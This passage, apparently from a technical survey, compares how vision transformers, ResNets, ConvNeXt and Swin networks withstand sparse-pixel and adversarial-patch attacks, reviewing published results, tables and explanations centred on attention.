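ViT-B/16 has about 86 million weights and ResNet-50 about 26 million, and larger networks may be more robust whatever their design. With 20 pixels, the ensemble left 19.1% of images unbroken on Salman's ResNet-50 and 11.4% on the smaller ResNet-18, though clean accuracy probably accounts for part of this difference. Size is less likely to explain the XCiT result, since XCiT-S12 is about as large as ResNet-50.

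An XCiT is a hybrid that uses convolutional layers to turn the image into tokens, and each later block applies small convolutions to neighbouring tokens. Its attention computes weights between feature channels, using information from all tokens, while a ViT's attention computes weights between pairs of tokens. The robustness of XCiT-S12 is therefore weak support for the idea that attention between distant patches protects ViT-B/16. That robustness could just as well come from the convolutions, or from their combination with attention.

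Some evidence suggests that the way a transformer reads its input affects its robustness. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced the simple patch-cutting step of a ViT with a convolutional stem, a short stack of convolutional layers. Among their ImageNet networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, this ViT was the best at resisting ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, which were not used in training. Those attacks do not limit the number of pixels changed, so whether the stem also helps against attacks that do remains to be tested.

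### Swin, ConvNeXt and other designs

Two papers mentioned earlier also tested attacks on transformers, but neither gives a usable comparison for scattered pixels. Duhme and colleagues included two ViTs and two Swin transformers, which compute attention within small windows of the image. They chose the Swin models to match ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 in the amount of computation they need, which is a suitable basis for comparing the architectures. However, their main sparsity curves average over all the networks, and their attacks limit the ℓp norm instead of the number of pixels changed.

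Korotkova and Katrutsa attacked a ViT and a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 under an ℓ1 limit. The ViT works on enlarged images with 150,528 channel values and the ResNet on the original 3,072, so the same limit is not equivalent for the two models. After ten Frank–Wolfe steps, the ViT's reported accuracy at all four limits matches the ResNet's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. At the largest limit, the ViT's reported accuracy drops from 97.21% after five steps to 92.08% after ten.

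*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* compares three networks of similar size, all trained on CIFAR-10 to resist sparse attacks: PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18; ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network with several design features borrowed from transformers; and Swin-T. To save time, training used one step of sPGD per image instead of the usual 20. A network trained this way may learn to resist only this weak attack.

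The table gives robust accuracy against the full ensemble with 20 pixels for three training methods. Fast-LS-ℓ₀ is the paper's own method, which smooths the training loss, partly by replacing the single correct label with a mixture of labels.

| Training method | PreActResNet-18 | ConvNeXt-T | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step sAT | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| One-step sTRADES | 31.0% | 71.0% | 43.2% |
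| Fast-LS-ℓ₀ | 63.0% | 78.6% | 58.9% |

Which architecture tested as more robust depended on the training method. The transformer beat the ResNet by 12 points with one-step sTRADES but trailed it by four with Fast-LS-ℓ₀. The four-point gap is probably not an accident of one run, because repeated training runs of the ResNet with Fast-LS-ℓ₀ varied by only about 0.7 points.

The paper attributes Swin's weaker result to the fact that transformers are known to be hard to train on small datasets without pretraining. This would also fit XCiT's somewhat better result, since that network was pretrained, although it was trained against a different kind of attack. If this explanation is right, the four-point deficit is due more to a shortage of training images than to a weakness of attention.

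ConvNeXt had the highest robust accuracy under all three methods. With Fast-LS-ℓ₀, it led the other convolutional network by 15.6 points, nearly four times the gap between that network and Swin. The training settings differed because each newer design used those of its own CIFAR-10 implementation, and differences in clean accuracy may account for part of the lead. ConvNeXt, which is purely convolutional, still has the highest robust accuracy at 20 pixels of any CIFAR-10 model discussed here.

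## Does it matter where the pixels fall in a transformer's patches?

The placement of the pixels does matter. An attacker who changes every pixel in one or two patches usually fools a vision transformer more often than a ResNet of similar size, but one who changes only a few pixels in each patch usually fools the ResNet more often. Scattering the same number of pixels across the image tends to be a stronger attack on both kinds of network than confining them to one patch, though confining them weakens the attack much more on a ResNet.

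A 16×16 patch has 256 pixels, or about 0.5% of a 224×224 image.

### How one changed pixel spreads

The first layer of a ResNet-50 slides a 7×7 filter across the image two pixels at a time, so changing one pixel affects the output at no more than 16 of the filter's 12,544 positions. These positions overlap, so neighbouring pixels affect many of the same outputs. Later layers spread the change further.

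In ViT-B/16, a learned matrix turns the 768 numbers of each patch into a token. Changing one pixel changes three of those numbers, so the token moves by a combination of three fixed columns of the matrix. Changes to other pixels in the same patch add to this movement. An attacker who controls all 256 pixels of a patch can push its token in almost any direction, as far as valid colours allow. If the attacker instead scatters 256 pixels evenly over the image, each patch gets one or two, and its token can move in only three or six dimensions.

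Attention then spreads the change. Each token produces a query, a key and a value. The score Zᵢⱼ measures how well token i's query matches token j's key, and the weight that token i gives to token j is

αᵢⱼ = exp(Zᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(Zᵢₘ).

Token i's new content is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. An altered token can therefore affect the others through its value, which is what it contributes, and through its key, which determines how much weight it gets.

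Suppose the 197 tokens (196 patches and the class token) all start with equal scores. Each has a weight of 0.5%, so a change in one token's value reaches the others at 0.5% of its strength. Raising the score of its key can have a much larger effect:

| Rise in score | True weight | Weight predicted from the initial gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 43% | 3.0% |
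| 8 | 94% | 4.5% |

This is the problem of large changes again. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) found that the part of the gradient passing through the attention weights in trained transformers was typically about 20 times smaller than the part passing through the values, so an ordinary gradient attack treats the weights as nearly fixed. They also explain how one key can attract almost every query at once. When the queries form one cluster and the keys another, moving a single key towards the query cluster raises its score with every query.

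### Filling whole tokens

Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde (2021), in *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers*, attacked about 300 ImageNet images with full access to each network. Their attack picks the patches with the steepest gradients, then changes every pixel in them without limit. They included DeiT, a ViT variant with a more data-efficient training recipe, and MLP-Mixer, which cuts the image into the same patches but combines them with fixed learned weights instead of attention. This table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, by the number of 16×16 blocks changed:

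| Network | None | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 88.7 | 13.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| DeiT | 85.7 | 17.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| MLP-Mixer | 83.8 | 26.9 | 5.3 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet-50 | 85.4 | 19.9 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Wide ResNet | 87.0 | 26.6 | 10.0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| ResNet-101 | 85.7 | 49.5 | 32.2 | 8.6 | 1.7 |

With 20 blocks, only ResNet-101 still classified any images correctly (0.3%), and with 40 no network did.

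The paper's headline gap of about 30 percentage points comes from ResNet-101, which is an outlier. For a single block, the gap between DeiT and ResNet-50 is under three points and could easily be due to chance.

They also kept the number of blocks at five and varied their size:

| Network | 1×1 (5 pixels) | 4×4 (80 pixels) | 8×8 (320 pixels) | 16×16 (1,280 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 71.1 | 55.2 | 9.3 | 0 |
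| DeiT | 78.4 | 68.8 | 8.3 | 0 |
| MLP-Mixer | 76.4 | 54.5 | 17.6 | 5.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 62.1 | 40.5 | 12.0 | 0.3 |
| Wide ResNet | 44.9 | 28.2 | 9.6 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 75.1 | 64.8 | 38.9 | 8.6 |

(The last MLP-Mixer figure conflicts with the 0 in the previous table.) Both transformers do better than ResNet-50 and the wide ResNet with 4×4 blocks, but they lose that advantage with 8×8 blocks, which fill a quarter of a token.

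### Packing or scattering the same number of pixels

Block size changes the number of pixels as well as their arrangement. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, separated the two by fixing the share of the image that may change and varying the number of patches it may occupy. They attacked 2,500 ImageNet images and report these percentages still classified correctly:

| Share changed | Patches allowed | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 | DeiT-B | ResNet-152 |
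|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1 | 69.0 | 57.0 | 73.0 | 58.6 |
| 0.05% | all | 68.4 | 49.2 | 67.0 | 53.9 |
| 0.3% | 1 | 26.8 | 30.7 | 41.2 | 29.9 |
| 0.3% | all | 14.0 | 0.8 | 16.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.6% | 2 | 3.2 | 11.2 | 10.4 | 11.5 |
| 0.6% | all | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

At 0.3%, confining the changes to one patch saves 30 percentage points of ResNet-50's accuracy but only 13 of DeiT-S's. That difference is enough to reverse their order. Within a single patch, the order of these two networks flips somewhere between 0.1% and 0.3% of the image, or roughly 50 to 150 of the 256 pixels. For the larger pair, DeiT-B is still ahead at 0.4%, when about four-fifths of the patch has changed. (The attack's mask has one entry per number in a patch, so the shares may count channel values instead of pixels.)

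The figures for small shares of pixels overstate robustness. An attack allowed to use all patches can choose any solution that uses only 32, so it should do at least as well. Yet at 0.05% of pixels, the attack on ResNet-50 left 49.2% of images unbroken with all patches and 38.5% with 32. BruSLeAttack, which uses only the model's scores, did far better on a standard ResNet-50: with 20 pixels, it left 27.6% of initially correct images unbroken. Fu and colleagues use gradients to update a top-k mask, much as sPGD does, so their attack probably has similar trouble choosing pixels.

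For 256 scattered pixels, Joshi and colleagues found 4.7% for DeiT and 14.0% for ResNet-50. Fu and colleagues found the opposite ranking at nearly the same budget, with 3.6% for DeiT-S and 0.2% for ResNet-50. The transformer results are similar, so the disagreement is about the ResNet. Joshi and colleagues chose the pixels once, from the gradient at the original image, and never revised them. Their 14.0% therefore probably includes many images that the model would misclassify under a better search, though the two papers may also have used different trained weights.

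For small budgets, scattering the pixels works better than grouping them in a square, even against a transformer. When Lovisotto and colleagues confined a white-box attack to an 8×8 square (64 pixels) in the corner of the image, ViT-B still classified 50.1% of all images correctly, or 59% of those it classified correctly before the attack. With 40 scattered pixels, BruSLeAttack left a ViT-B/16 correct on only 25.4% of the images it had initially classified correctly. Enlarging the corner square to 16×16 reduced ViT-B's accuracy to 0.1% of all images.

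*CaptionFool* (2026) reports a result that seems to contradict this. In attacks on an image-captioning model, changing seven of 577 patches (1.2% of the image) was enough, but the scattered version needed to change 25–35% of the pixels. A seven-patch perturbation is itself one way to choose 1.2% of the pixels, so the best possible scattered attack would need no more than that. The 25–35% figure probably reflects the search method, a sparse variant of Patch-Fool, more than the model.

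### Where the white-box studies disagree

The most careful comparison of architectures is in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021). They trained each ResNet with the same recipe as a DeiT of similar size and accuracy, then attacked images that both networks classified correctly. Perturbing one full patch fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of images and ResNet-50 on 30.6%. With two patches, the rates were 95.4% and 59.3%. Training differences therefore can't explain the transformer's weakness to whole patches. They can still matter a great deal, though. Adding group normalisation to a ResNet-18 that already used weight standardisation raised its fooling rate on CIFAR-10 from 51.3% to 71.1%.

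The training recipe may also explain a disagreement about faint changes. When Fu and colleagues changed each value in one patch by at most 8/255, DeiT-S kept 66.8% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 51.2%. They concluded that transformers are weaker only when the changes are strong. At the same limit, Gu and colleagues fooled DeiT-small on 4.1% of images and ResNet-50 on 2.9%, so the transformer was slightly weaker. Fu and colleagues used the official pretrained weights, which come from different recipes. They also picked the patch that seemed most influential, using attention for DeiT-S and gradients for ResNet-50, whereas Gu and colleagues averaged over positions.

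The position of an adversarial patch matters much more on a ResNet than on DeiT, a transformer. Gu and colleagues found that patches near the centre fool ResNets most often, even in photographs whose main object is in a corner, while all positions work about equally well on DeiT. They suggest this is because central pixels affect more of a ResNet's neurons. When Lovisotto and colleagues moved the patch from the corner to the centre, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 31.1%, while DeiT-B's fell only from 13.1% to 11.7%. Testing only the corner therefore exaggerates how much more robust the ResNet is.

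Aligning a patch with the token grid helps the attacker but isn't essential. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) describes earlier transformer patches as needing precise alignment, because Gu and colleagues found that a finished patch almost always fails after moving by one pixel. On DeiT-small, the moved patch worked in about 0.3% of cases, compared with 8.4% after a move of 16 pixels, which lines it up with the next token. But Gu and colleagues still fooled DeiT-small on 47.9% of images when they optimised a new patch for a random, unaligned position, where it can cover parts of up to four tokens.

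The choice of optimiser also affects the size of the gap. When Lovisotto and colleagues added momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, accuracy under attack fell from 36.0% to 16.8% for DeiT-B but only from 55.1% to 49.0% for ResNet-50. Gu and colleagues describe plain gradient ascent, so their 61.5% may understate how easily a patch fools DeiT-small. Fu and colleagues used an optimiser with momentum, and their attack on DeiT-small failed on only 7.4% of images, even with randomly chosen patches.

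### Is attention the cause?

The Patch-Fool attack picks the patch that receives the most attention in the fifth layer, then maximises both the classification error and the attention paid to that patch. In Fu and colleagues' tests, selecting the patch by attention and adding the attention objective both seem to contribute little. On DeiT-B, choosing the patch by attention instead of at random lowered accuracy from 24.8% to 22.1%, and the attention objective lowered it further to 19.0%. Simply adding the two objectives raised accuracy to 63.5%, so they had to remove the part of the gradient where the two conflict.

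Lovisotto and colleagues argue that the attention term should increase the attention scores rather than the final weights, whose gradients are tiny. With momentum, their version lowered accuracy on the higher-resolution ViT-B from 13.2% to 1.9%, and on DeiT-B from 16.8% to 13.1%. The Patch-Fool term left accuracy on DeiT-B at 52.9%, a much weaker attack than using no attention term. Their rerun may have left out the correction for conflicting gradients, since the result resembles the 63.5% above, and that could make the comparison unfair.

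Their clearest intervention was on DETR, an object detector that feeds the output of a convolutional network into a transformer. They optimised a patch covering less than 0.64% of the image to attract attention in the first transformer layer, with no reward for wrong outputs. The detection score fell from 54.4 to 2.1 out of 100 on one version of DETR and from 53.0 to 29.5 on another. Misdirecting attention can therefore be enough to break a model, but these results are for detection and don't show how much misdirected attention explains the gap between image classifiers.

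Gu and colleagues divided all of the classifier's attention scores by a temperature above 1. In the example with 197 tokens, a temperature of 2 cuts the altered token's weight from 94% to 22%. They report that this made DeiT more robust to patches and rarely reduced its accuracy on unaltered images. This is good evidence that concentrated attention contributes to the weakness, although the new temperature also changes the gradients the attacker follows.

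Comparisons with other designs support the same conclusion, but less directly, because those designs differ in several respects. A single patch fooled MLP-Mixer on 31.4% of images, about as often as it fooled ResNet-50, so cutting the image into patches is probably not the cause on its own. Swin transformers were as robust as convolutional networks. Gu and colleagues conjecture that attention within small, shifting windows prevents one patch from dominating, but they did not test this separately.

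Recent work mostly builds on the attention explanation. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) attributes the effect of adversarial patches on ViTs to "attention hijack". *PatchGuard* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that attention spread over more tokens is harder to attack, and finds that medical images with more widely spread attention are less vulnerable. The medical result is a correlation between groups of images that may differ in other ways. *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) preserves much of a transformer's accuracy by filtering out suspicious regions. It classifies 46.3% of ImageNet images correctly under four patches of 1% each, compared with 79.8% without an attack. None of these results overturns the finding that whole patches are a weak point of undefended transformers.

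### Patch attacks that see only a label

DevoPatch, the rectangle attack by Chen and colleagues described earlier, gives the opposite ranking. It evolves the rectangle's corners and shrinks the rectangle while the label stays wrong. SparseEvo can't search this way because each bit in its mask can change independently, so the 1s may not stay together.

It adapts differential evolution to whole numbers by adding the full difference between two random candidates to the best one:

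| | Top | Left | Bottom | Right | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate | 40 | 50 | 180 | 190 | 19,600 |
| Difference between two others | 2 | −1 | −3 | 1 | |
| Sum | 42 | 49 | 177 | 191 | 19,170 |
| After random changes of −1, 0 or 1 | 43 | 49 | 177 | 190 | 18,894 |

The new rectangle replaces the worst candidate if it has a smaller area and the label is still wrong. With the usual factor of 0.5, a difference of one pixel would often round down to zero and stop the search.

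In untargeted attacks, the final rectangle covered an average of 10.0% of the image on ResNet-152, 13.8% on ViT-B/16 and 14.8% on MLP-Mixer. In targeted attacks, the averages were 23.8%, 26.0% and 25.5%, respectively. Chen and colleagues suggest that dividing the image into separate patches "probably" limits the effect of local noise, but they did not test this explanation.

Another plausible explanation is that the rectangle is a piece of an ordinary photograph, with no pixels optimised to attract attention. Gu and colleagues found that DeiT copes better than ResNet with ordinary damage such as blur or noise. With 96 of the 196 patches damaged, DeiT-small misclassified 7.4% of images and ResNet-50 18.2%. Their attention maps suggest that DeiT gives less weight to the damaged patches, so attention may protect it from accidental damage while also making it vulnerable to an attacker.

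DevoPatch's areas are also far above the minimum. The 13.8% on ViT-B/16 is about 27 tokens' worth of pixels, while a white-box attacker usually needs only one. Search settings matter as much as the architecture. Raising the factor on the difference between candidates from 1 to 4 reduced the area on ResNet-152 from 10.0% to 6.9%, but took about five times as many queries. Population size matters too, unlike in SparseEvo. In a test with different starting settings, going from 10 candidates to 30 reduced the area from 12.2% to 8.1%. This makes sense because the differences between candidates determine the steps.

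*Decision-based Black-box Attack Against Vision Transformers via Patch-wise Adversarial Removal* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2021) introduces PAR, an attack that removes noise in squares instead of adding it. PAR starts with a misclassified noisy image and restores the original pixels in the 56×56 square that contains the most noise. It keeps the change if the label stays wrong. After trying every noisy square, it halves the square size and repeats, down to 7×7. The search is greedy, keeps a single candidate, and minimises the ℓ2 norm rather than the number of changed pixels.

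PAR reduced the median noise by 84% on both a small ViT (from 96.3 to 15.1) and ResNet-101 (from 58.6 to 9.2). Shi and colleagues designed it for transformers, arguing from sensitivity maps that sensitivity to noise varies more between regions of the image in a ViT than in a convolutional network. But the equal percentage reductions suggest that removing noise in squares suits both architectures. PAR also doesn't depend on the token grid, since its squares of 56, 28, 14 and 7 pixels don't line up with 16-pixel patches. Its advantage comes largely from starting with big squares. On the ViT, starting with 7×7 squares instead left nearly three times as much noise after 1,000 queries.
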